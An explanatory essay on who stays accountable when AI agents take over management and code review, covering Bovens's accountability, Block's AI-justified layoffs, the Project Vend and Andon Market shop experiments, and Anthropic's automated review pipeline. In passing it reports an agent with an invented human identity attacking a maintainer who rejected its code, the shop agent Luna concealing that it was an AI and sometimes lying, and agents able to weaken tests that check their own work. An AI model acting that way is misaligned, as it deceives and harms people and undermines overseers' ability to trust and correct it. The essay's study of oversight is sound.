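# AI in place of managers and reviewers, and who is accountable when no human understands what was built

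## What managers and reviewers do, and what accountability requires

Managers and reviewers hold oversight roles, which means they direct, check or approve other people's work and can stop it. Companies have begun to delegate parts of these roles to AI systems, which assign tasks, check changes to software and sometimes approve releases. A manager who delegates a task or decision hands it to another party but keeps some formal authority over it. It is less clear whether that manager can answer for work that no human has read or understood. Most of the evidence comes from software companies. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) states that AI can now write code faster than people can review it.

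### One change to a payment system

Suppose an online shop keeps losing sales at the last step because the bank is slow to reply, the shop's software reports a failure, and the customer gives up. A product manager hears about this from customer support, decides it matters more than the other jobs on the month's list, and gives it to a developer on the payments team.

The developer could write the fix by hand, but these days may well describe the problem to an agent instead. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agent reads the payment code and edits it so that the software retries the charge after ten seconds. It runs the tests (small programs that check whether the software still behaves as expected) and fixes whatever fails. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before the team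 accepts it.

Newman and colleagues describe the usual next steps. The author or an automatic tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author replies or revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Firms differ in whose approval they want. Google asks for approval from another engineer, an owner of that part of the code, and someone qualified to judge whether the change follows the programming language's style. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends tests, two different AI reviewers and a security check for a payments change, in addition to approval from a human who owns the system.

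After the approvals, the developer merges the change into the shop's software. A release manager sends the new version to a few customers and then to everyone. If it malfunctions, the engineer on call can revert the change, which restores the old code but does not refund customers.

When the bank replies late, the first charge has sometimes gone through, so a second attempt can charge the customer twice. A careful programmer gives both attempts the same ID so that the bank can recognise and ignore the repeat. Suppose the agent's version creates a new ID each time. The tests still pass, because the simulated bank they use either accepts at once or refuses. On the first busy Saturday, several thousand customers pay twice, and some go overdrawn. The head of payments has to answer to the directors, the bank, the customers and possibly a regulator for a few lines that an agent wrote and a reviewer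 perhaps skimmed.

### The work inside the two jobs

In this story, the product manager set a priority and assigned the work. Managers also pass information up and down, for instance by telling the directors that the fix will be late. They settle disputes between teams, such as when the payments team wants another week of testing and the sales team wants the release before a holiday. They develop people, say by pairing a junior developer with someone who knows the bank's systems, and they impose consequences such as promotions, warnings and moves to another team.

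One person need not do all of this. A program can pass on a status report or match a task to whoever is free. Imposing consequences is harder to separate from the rest, because it presupposes that the employee owes the manager an explanation and that the manager may judge it. The functions also depend on one another. Junior developers get much of their training from comments on pull requests. In Newman and colleagues' survey at a large multinational software company, 62% of the developers who answered the question agreed that review felt less like mentoring since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee said of reviewing colleagues' work, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI system inside a coding agent).

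The two main functions of review are finding defects and spreading understanding. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied developers and managers at Microsoft and found that their main reason for review, though not the only one, was finding defects. The researchers also classified hundreds of review comments, which had less to do with defects than the developers expected. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) emphasizes these findings and argues that agents should take over most reviewing. He cites another Microsoft study to support the claim that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors of logic. The double charge is an error of that kind. A reviewer who has worked with banks might ask what happens when only the reply goes missing, but many reviewers would not.

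Review also serves understanding, which means being able to explain how a thing works and predict what a change to it will do. Whoever reads the retry code properly learns how the shop communicates with the bank, and knows where to look on that Saturday. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". The survey results are mixed on whether AI has already weakened this role. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

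Reviewing a change also makes the reviewer share responsibility for it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, one of them a large European bank, and found that they expected people to remain responsible for review even as AI does more of it. The paper describes review as a way for teams to share and reinforce responsibility, and notes that tools cannot bear any. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports that accountability for quality worked like a social contract among human reviewers. With an AI reviewer, engineers still held themselves to their own professional standards, but they no longer owed this to their peers.

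### Accountability in Bovens's sense

Someone who answers only to a private standard is not accountable in the sense that most AI researchers use. They borrow their definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials were accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

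Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. Kun (2025) takes the same view in *Can AI be Accountable?* and illustrates it with Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king of England, and all twenty-five could enforce the charter with arms if he gave no redress. One of his modern examples is a manager who acts as the forum for a company's AI developers through a review.

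A pull request fits the definition of accountability well. The author explains the change, and the reviewer questions it, judges it and can block it. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences. Code review is therefore, among other things, a small and very frequent exercise in accountability, and it depends on authors who can explain their changes. That ability is weakening. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common since AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less common. One reviewer reported asking authors why they had done something and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

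The definition also rules out some things that companies call accountability. If an agent keeps a complete log of its actions and the company publishes it, Bovens would call that transparency, which may be useful to a forum but cannot replace one. Rules and orders that steer conduct beforehand are a form of control rather than accountability, which concerns what somebody has already done. People who expect questions later do tend to behave differently, however.

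Moral responsibility is a separate question of whether a person deserves blame, which depends on what that person could have done and known. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without personal fault. The shop may owe its customers refunds even if every employee took reasonable care, and an insurer may cover the refunds without anyone explaining what happened.

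The head of payments has to explain herself to the directors although she never saw the change. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability. Whoever is at the top answers to outsiders for everyone below, while each middle manager answers to the boss and holds the staff to account. He concedes that this is a poor basis for punishment, since the person who takes the blame may have contributed very little. Judging people by their own contributions is fairer, but outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. AI agents add more contributors, and they may leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

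### The IBM line

According to a much-quoted slogan, a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". The slogan appears in a photograph of a typed page, supposedly IBM training material from 1979.

The slogan's attribution to IBM may well be right, but it rests on one photograph and one person's word. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the photograph first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by @bumblebike, who said the page came from internal training in 1979. The same user wrote in 2021 that a flood had destroyed the original two years earlier. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it. That counts against the page only a little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an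 article on IBM's own website, credits the words to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source, and Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". The worry is older than the slogan's supposed date. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) recalls that the magazine's writer Burck told businesses sixty years earlier not to "abdicate responsibility" to the judgement of computers.

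The slogan's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and hierarchical organisations break that rule every day. The directors of the shop answer for thousands of decisions that they never saw. A computer could make some of those decisions too, provided that somebody else is really in a position to answer for them. The article on IBM's site that opens with the slogan goes on to say that AI will "almost certainly" make some management decisions.

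In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the premise. He argues that people already hold computers to higher standards than they hold one another, and can usually detect a computer's bad behaviour more easily and intervene more drastically. A computer cannot suffer social punishment, but he says punishment was only ever a means to an end. This argument has some merit. Kun also thinks that the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future, and Kun's model of the process ends with updates to the AI. But Masley is mostly describing control rather than accountability. Somebody still has to notice the double charges, decide that they are unacceptable and pay for the repair, and a customer who wants to know why they happened still has no explanation after the company replaces the model.

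Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Expertise does not make someone a director. An institution has to confer the role, and it confers it on those it expects to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. Nobody can sue an AI system or send it to prison, and better engineering will not change that.

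### Four conditions

If the machine cannot answer, a person or a company has to, and a job title is not enough to make that possible. Whether anyone really can answer for a piece of delegated work comes down to four conditions:

1. Someone had control: before the harm, a person could have stopped or changed the decision.
2. Someone could know: that person had the information, time and skill to see that harm was likely.
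3. Someone can explain: afterwards, a person can give a true account of what happened and why.
4. Someone can bear consequences: a penalty or a duty to repair can reach a person or an organisation and matter to it.

People ask about control and knowledge before they blame anyone. Explanation and consequences come from Bovens's definition, which doesn't cover whether the actor could have prevented anything. Someone can therefore meet some of these conditions but not others, as easily happens in the payment example.

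Suppose the reviewer had the power to block the change but only ten minutes to review a pull request of three thousand lines. The reviewer had control on paper, but probably could not have known about the fault. Or suppose a customer support worker had seen the same fault at a previous employer and warned the team in a message. The worker knew about the fault but had no authority to delay the release, and the release manager, who did, never saw the message.

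Explanation can fail even when both of the earlier conditions hold. The reviewer may have had the time and skill to find the fault but approved the change because the tests passed. When the directors ask why each attempt got a new number, the developer does not know, and the agent's reasoning is gone. Osmani notes that teams usually discard that reasoning once the code exists, and he suggests attaching it to the pull request. That would help show how the agent did the task, but the directors also want to know why a person thought the result was good enough to release. Conversely, engineers may work out exactly how the double charge arose, but find that it came from a quirk in the bank's systems that nobody at the shop could have known about in advance.

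Better records would settle some of these cases. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal about decisions at AI companies, recommends recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. Pull requests already record a fair amount of this as a by-product, including who approved a change, but they can't show whether that person understood it.

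Sometimes no one can be penalized for an agent's actions. Nguyen and colleagues examined a case involving OpenClaw, a freely available agent program. An agent running on it attacked the person who maintained an open-source project's code after he rejected the agent's pull request. The agent was using an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the only actor anyone could point to was the agent, which could not be penalized.

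A company with customers and a bank account does not have that problem. It can refund the double charges and dismiss the head of payments within days, which satisfies the fourth condition even if the other three have failed. Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability". Whether that person can do more than bear legal accountability depends on how much time, information and authority the company gives them.

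## The argument for replacing managers with AI, and the trials so far

In most companies, middle managers pass on much of that information and hold some of that authority. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, thinks software can now pass on the information, so companies can do without permanent middle managers. He and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, make the case at length in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, which Sequoia published on 31 March 2026. Dorsey had announced about 4,000 job cuts at Block five weeks earlier, so the essay is partly a defence of those cuts.

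### The argument in five steps

Dorsey and Botha tell the history of large organisations as a long effort to move information. In the Roman army, eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of about 5,000. At every level a commander collected news from below and passed decisions down. The Prussian general staff, the American railways and the modern corporation refined the same arrangement. Spotify, Zappos and Valve experimented with flatter structures but ran into trouble, in the essay's account because they had no other way of moving information that worked as well at scale. The argument comes down to this:

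1. Hierarchy exists to route information up, down and across an organisation.
2. One person can effectively manage only about three to eight others.
3. A large company therefore needs many layers of managers, and every extra layer slows the information down.
4. An AI system can now keep an up-to-date model of the whole company and give each employee the context that a manager used to relay.
5. So a company with such a system needs no permanent middle management.

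The second and third steps can be put into numbers. A company of 6,000 needs five levels of staff below the chief executive if everyone above the bottom level manages eight people, and eight levels if they each manage three. But the limit is less firm than Dorsey and Botha suggest. Their Roman example exceeds it twice, with ten tents to a century and ten cohorts to a legion. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees for each manager.

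How many people someone can manage depends on what the manager does for each of them. Forwarding fifty status reports is quick, and software could make it quicker. Reading fifty people's work closely enough to judge it takes far longer, and a better picture of the company would shorten that only a little. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first step, because if managers do more than route information, a system that routes it better removes only part of the need for them.

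### What Block wants to build

Two models are central to the system. The company model draws on employees' work records. Most Block staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code, designs and plans already exist in a form that software can read. An AI system would continuously use these records to work out what teams are building, what is holding them up and where the money and people are going. The customer model draws on payments. Block handles both sides of many purchases, the buyer's through Cash App and the seller's through Square, and Dorsey and Botha consider this data more reliable than surveys, on which people lie.

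An "intelligence layer" uses the models to combine what Dorsey and Botha call capabilities, such as lending, payments and payroll, into products for individual customers, which it delivers through apps and card readers. For example, if the customer model's data from earlier years shows that a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a slow season, the layer arranges a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments to fit and offers it to the owner before the owner has thought of borrowing. No product manager decides to create that loan. If the layer needs a capability that Block lacks, the failed attempt goes on the list of things to build. The layer would do much of what the product manager did in the story of the double charges.

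People would fill three roles. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run the capabilities, the models and the apps. Directly responsible individuals, or DRIs, each own a problem that cuts across teams. A DRI might have ninety days to stop one group of merchants from leaving Block, with full authority to take people and resources from other teams. Player-coaches would replace traditional managers, training the people around them while still writing code or designing products.

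Dorsey and Botha leave people to handle ethical decisions, novel situations and high-stakes moments when a mistake could be "existential". The list is sensible, but someone has to recognise when a case belongs on it. Retrying a failed charge after ten seconds looked routine until it charged customers twice. If the intelligence layer sorts the cases, people will see only the novel ones that it classifies as novel, and Dorsey and Botha don't say who would check the rest.

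### Block since February

On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He attributed the cuts to AI tools and smaller teams, and insisted the business was strong. Other companies were removing managers too. Munis notes that Amazon had cut 14,000 corporate jobs the previous autumn, partly to remove layers of management.

Many observers doubted the stated reason. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes a widespread suspicion that companies were presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Block had ordinary reasons to cut costs. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that Dorsey conceded to a critic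 that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, which he blamed on a split between the Square and Cash App organisations. It also reports his new target of more than $2 million in gross profit per employee.

Block is now on course to reach the target. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* gives a gross profit of $3.24 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier, and a forecast of $12.63 billion for the whole year. With 6,000 employees, that forecast is about $2.1 million per employee. Gross profit had grown by 24% in the last quarter before the cuts, so losing two-fifths of the staff has barely slowed its growth. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before, and that other businesses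 could copy its approach.

These results are decent evidence that Block could do without many of the people it dismissed, but much weaker evidence that AI has replaced its managers. A company that had over-hired could expect to lose many staff without much harm, with or without AI. The totals also do not distinguish managers from engineers or support workers, and customers keep paying for existing products for a while even if a company has begun to coordinate badly.

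The reorganisation has continued. In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace in which AI agents are members alongside employees. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that the software logs every action under the agent's own identity. That should help an investigator find out which agent did what, but the log doesn't make anyone responsible for explaining it. In October, Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, predicted that companies would list agents on their organisation charts and said she had heard of a couple already doing so. Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026) reports that employees would train and deploy these agents, which would make many employees managers of a sort.

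On 4 November, a day after its good third-quarter results, Block told more employees that they would lose their jobs. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, according to Baller Alert, citing Business Insider. Block has not disclosed how many jobs were cut. In its internal message, Block mentioned better tools for routine tasks and new reporting lines, but not AI. In February, Dorsey had defended making one deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

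In March, within weeks of the first cuts, Block took back at least four people. One said the company had blamed his layoff on a clerical error. Particle's *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs* adds that a recruiter returned after his manager appealed to leaders up to and including Dorsey, and that a technical lead won back some teammates by arguing that the cuts had left critical work understaffed. These are four cases out of more than 4,000, and Dorsey had said in advance that some decisions would be wrong. But the episode bears on what managers are for, because the manager and the technical lead each knew something that whoever drew up the list had missed, and had enough standing to get a decision changed.

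### What managers do besides route information

The essay's historical examples involve authority as well as information. Dorsey and Botha write that each Roman commander "held defined authority". They also say that Daniel McCallum drew the first organisation chart, for a New York railway in the 1850s, when train collisions were killing people. Preventing a collision requires knowing where the trains are and having someone who can order one of them to wait.

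Two teams can both have a complete and accurate picture of the company and still disagree about what to do. A payments team might want more testing because it would suffer most from a fault, while a sales team wants an earlier release because it would suffer most from a delay. Somebody has to choose between them, and the losing side has to accept the choice.

It is harder to judge whether AI would handle bad news better than managers do. The company model can use only what reaches the records, and an employee may tell a manager that a project is failing without wanting to type it into a system that the chief executive can search. Dorsey and Botha prefer payment data to surveys because people lie on surveys, yet much of their company model would rest on what employees write about their own work. Some workplace agents might make employees even more guarded. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI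 Coworker Who Won’t Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) describes Junior, a virtual employee from the startup Kuse AI, which began messaging a sales team at 5:47 one morning about follow-ups that nobody had scheduled. But some human managers hide bad news to protect themselves, and a system that reads test results and missed deadlines directly could expose it.

Managers also take blame. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, each layer of an organization answers to the one above. If a company removes its middle layers, thousands of people answer directly to a few executives, who cannot question many of them carefully.

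Dorsey and Botha would probably reply that they have moved these functions rather than abolished them. Player-coaches can hear bad news and train people, and the DRI is a named person who is responsible for the outcome and has real authority over resources. A single DRI would be an improvement for the many conventional companies that split responsibility for a problem among several managers. The arrangement helps less with disputes, since two DRIs with full authority may want the same engineers in the same month. Either an executive settles that, which restores the hierarchy, or the AI system does, and then the DRI is no longer fully in charge of the outcome.

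A DRI would also have to know a great deal. Suppose the intelligence layer offers short-term loans to several thousand of the restaurants that the DRI has ninety days to keep from leaving, and many cannot repay. To have had any chance of preventing this, the DRI needed to know that the layer was making the offers, which forecasts it relied on, how often such forecasts had been wrong, what limits the lending team had set, and how to stop the offers. To explain it afterwards, the DRI needs to find out why these restaurants received loans and why nobody intervened. If most of the answers come from the same company model and the same layer that made the offers, the DRI has little to check them against. Lending staff who know the loans first-hand could help, as could direct access to the underlying records. Loans also often go bad months after the borrower takes them out, by which time the DRI's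 ninety days are over and someone else may be responsible for the problem.

### One agent in charge of another

A few experiments have put an AI system in a manager's position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best documented one with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It lost money in the first phase, and employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

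Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase. The team moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in their shared chat channel. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise.

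After Cash became chief executive, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it, so the fall in discounts alone made Cash look more successful than it was. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

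Cash's other work was uneven. In one message to Claudius, it gave a quarterly target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but got the difference wrong by about $64. On some nights the two agents messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash enthusiastically approved an engineer's proposal for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and suggested using the same model for other goods. An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius was just as easy to mislead. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a group of colleagues had backed one name. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The human team had to step in and give the job to Cash, as planned.

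The shop started to make money, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, and attributes much of the improvement to better tools and to a rule that Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It says Cash failed because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so shared many of its weaknesses. Clothius did better, partly because it had a separate job.

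The experiment gives some support to Dorsey and Botha's claim about information, since showing Claudius the cost of its stock seems to have helped more than adding a boss. But the team changed the models, tools, prompts and management over the same period and ran no parallel shop without Cash, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Many customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick the agents for fun, which made the job harder than in an ordinary shop. The finding about discounts and refunds is probably the most useful one for a larger firm. A company that gives a supervising agent a target should also measure the losses the target leaves out. Cash had no people to manage, so the experiment cannot show how an agent would manage them.

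### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs went on to try that. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had found the company's agents capable with tools and small tasks but weak at long-term planning and general judgement. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. In 2026 the company nevertheless signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

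Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired people. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on a jobs site, held phone interviews of five to fifteen minutes and offered some applicants work after a single call. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if an applicant asked. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

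The legal arrangement limited what could go wrong, because Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna also told Sherwood News that it referred large purchases, new policies and changes to opening hours to a human board. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, similarly describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. But an agent's description of its own conduct is not strong evidence, and Moneywise reports that Luna routinely overpromised and sometimes lied.

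In August Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human for the first time. The AI, Luna, dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook provided for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in thirty days, and possible dismissal after that. Luna had written the handbook days before the employee started, but the text had since dropped out of Luna's working memory. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. On one of those 17 mornings, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

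The dismissal took several human interventions. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna at first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a member of staff then told Luna about earlier warnings, and that it agreed to dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, and a person told the employee. Calling this a firing by an AI overstates Luna's part. People raised the question of dismissal, supplied some of the facts, approved the result and carried it out, so they could have answered for the decision in all four of the ways that accountability requires.

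Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Seymour Cash was also too lenient, approving eight requests for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that its agents made poor business decisions because their training had made them eager to help. That eagerness may not last, and Petersson worries that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. When Andon Labs replayed the case with other models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while the weaker ones hesitated. But the replay covered only the final decision. In the shop, The Next Web reports, Luna had warned the employee and arranged extra training over several months, but it considered dismissal only after people told it to look up its own policy.

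An employee who had worked at Andon Market since it opened was untroubled by the dismissal. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more that the shop was losing money. The shop has made sales but no profit, though the company says it never expected to make one.

One dismissal in a shop with three employees is weak evidence about large firms. The shop had no rival departments or layers of staff, and Andon Labs had every reason to study each serious decision closely. A chain with a thousand shops would have less time for each decision, and some countries' laws restrict dismissals that software decides alone. But a chain might well run into the problem of the missing handbook, because Dorsey and Botha's proposal depends on a system that keeps an accurate picture of the company over months and acts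 on it without a reminder. Luna failed to do this even with few people to keep track of. Newer models may well manage it, but a company would need to test them over months of ordinary work, because a model can give a good answer when asked about a dismissal and still never raise the subject itself.

In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs from the shop, but customers had to order from Luna by telephone, and Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could see what they wanted but could not take their money, because nobody had given the staff permission to accept payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, The Next Web reports, and the mugs arrived broken. A larger company that gives an AI system its managers' authority would need to decide beforehand which employees can act when the system fails, and make sure they know enough to do it.

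## How automated review of AI-written software works

Companies have automated software review much further than management. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), published by the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, is one of the most detailed accounts of how this works. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code and does most of the reviewing. Wang and two co-authors, including Osmani, all work at Anthropic, which now sells parts of the process to other firms.

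The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for their review. It also counts the time people spend repairing bad code, because repairs could cancel out the hours saved on review.

### Why people cannot read everything

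Osmani explains that code review used to keep up with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merges a day into its main codebase in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. Claude Code's separate codebase is under similar pressure.

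Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's own chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. If a person spent ten minutes on each change, reading 17,000 a day would take about 354 people working eight hours a day and doing nothing else. May's merges would have needed 52 people, and 30,000 a day would need 625. On the busiest day, 52 people would have had about 50 seconds for each change.

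Ten minutes per change is only a guess. Many changes are probably a few lines long, while the payment retry that charged customers twice deserved an hour with someone who knew the bank's systems. But at any plausible reading speed, a company making this many changes cannot have a person read each one carefully. It may not need this many. Anthropic calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite", but a payments firm might reasonably prefer to make fewer changes and have someone read them all.

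### One change, from the first test to the release

Suppose the online shop adopts the Claude Code team's process, and an agent again writes retry code that gives each attempt to charge the customer a new ID. Each of the process's several layers has some chance of stopping the fault.

Most of the checking happens before the pull request is opened. The agent that wrote the code runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. The team asks it to show the output, not just report success. Another agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it has not already accepted the reasoning behind any mistakes.

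Osmani (2026) points out in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that a narrow test can pass while the feature is broken. He recommends end-to-end tests, which go through a whole purchase as a customer would, and property tests, in which someone states a rule that must always hold and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. One of his example rules is that doing something twice, as in a retry, must have the same effect as doing it once. The double charge breaks this rule. But the shop's simulated bank can only accept or refuse a charge, so the property test will also pass unless someone makes the simulated bank take the money and then fail to reply.

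Once the pull request is open, the required automated tests run on several kinds of computer, and any failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, a group of agents looks for bugs in parallel. Other agents check each finding and vote on whether it is real, and the system ranks the confirmed findings by severity. Voting reduces false alarms, but it could also discard a correct finding that only one agent understood. For example, if one agent finds a bug that occurs when the bank's reply goes missing, the others have to work through the same sequence of events to confirm it. The developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the agents are all Claude, so they may share blind spots.

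A separate security review then checks for weaknesses that an attacker could use. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. The retry is not really a security hole, so the security review would probably not flag it.

An AI classifier then sorts each change by risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Most of the time savings come from this step. If one change in twenty needed a person, 30,000 changes would require 1,500 reviews. At ten minutes each, these would take about 31 working days, compared with 625 if a person reviewed every change.

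Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. According to paddo, they include billing, the auto-updater and the files that control the automated tests. These choices are sensible because a billing fault takes customers' money, a broken updater might stop the company from delivering the fix, and an agent that could change the tests could weaken the checks on its own work.

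A person would see the shop's retry because it is in the billing code, but this protection depends on where the code is. If the agent had put the retry in a general networking library that the payment system uses, the list would not cover it. The shop would then depend on the classifier to detect that a change to networking could charge somebody twice.

After approval, the change joins a merge queue, which runs the tests again with the change added to the latest version of the software, because changes that work separately can fail together. The new feature then goes out behind a flag, a switch that lets the company turn it on for some users and off again without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then customers who choose the newest version, then those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, revert the change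 or write a fix.

Employees at the shop might buy things for weeks without getting a slow reply from the bank. A gradual release would help more, because the fault might reach a few hundred customers instead of several thousand. Fast rollback works well when restoring the old version ends the fault, but it gives much less protection when the fault has already moved money, deleted files or exposed private data.

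### How people left the loop

The team removed human reviewers gradually. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the automated reviewer and said that approval was "still a human call". The reviewer had raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% under human review to 54%, but these figures don't show how many of the comments mattered.

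By July, Claude alone was reviewing some of the Claude Code team's changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described a transition of more than six months. At first, people reviewed every change. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files when it concluded that automated review was catching every issue in them. The owners of the most critical code still read every change to it. For example, an owner must approve each edit to the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model.

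After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer. paddo reports that the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that does not raise its score on past incidents. Probably few companies have tested their human reviewers this systematically. The method is weak in one respect, because the test cases include only faults that somebody noticed. Wu's claim that the reviewer catches 100% of the issues in a file can only cover the issues people know about. Once people stop reading the file, they will discover fewer of the issues the reviewer misses.

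An automated reviewer can also flag too much. According to paddo, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight as agents kept finding problems and fixing them. Every fix is new code for the reviewer to criticise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. When Anthropic's engineers used Claude to look for flaws in their new system for storing code, they found the method very effective but sometimes "myopic", and had to steer Claude away from elaborate defences against hypothetical problems.

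The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. That seems right, because a change that still has serious faults by then may well have the wrong design, and more small repairs are unlikely to fix that.

In November, Anthropic began offering other companies a product called Claude Ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes its three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward deals with failed tests and reviewers' comments, and Claude Approvals, still in beta, takes part in the approval step that in March Anthropic had reserved for people. Each team still sets its own rules for what may merge.

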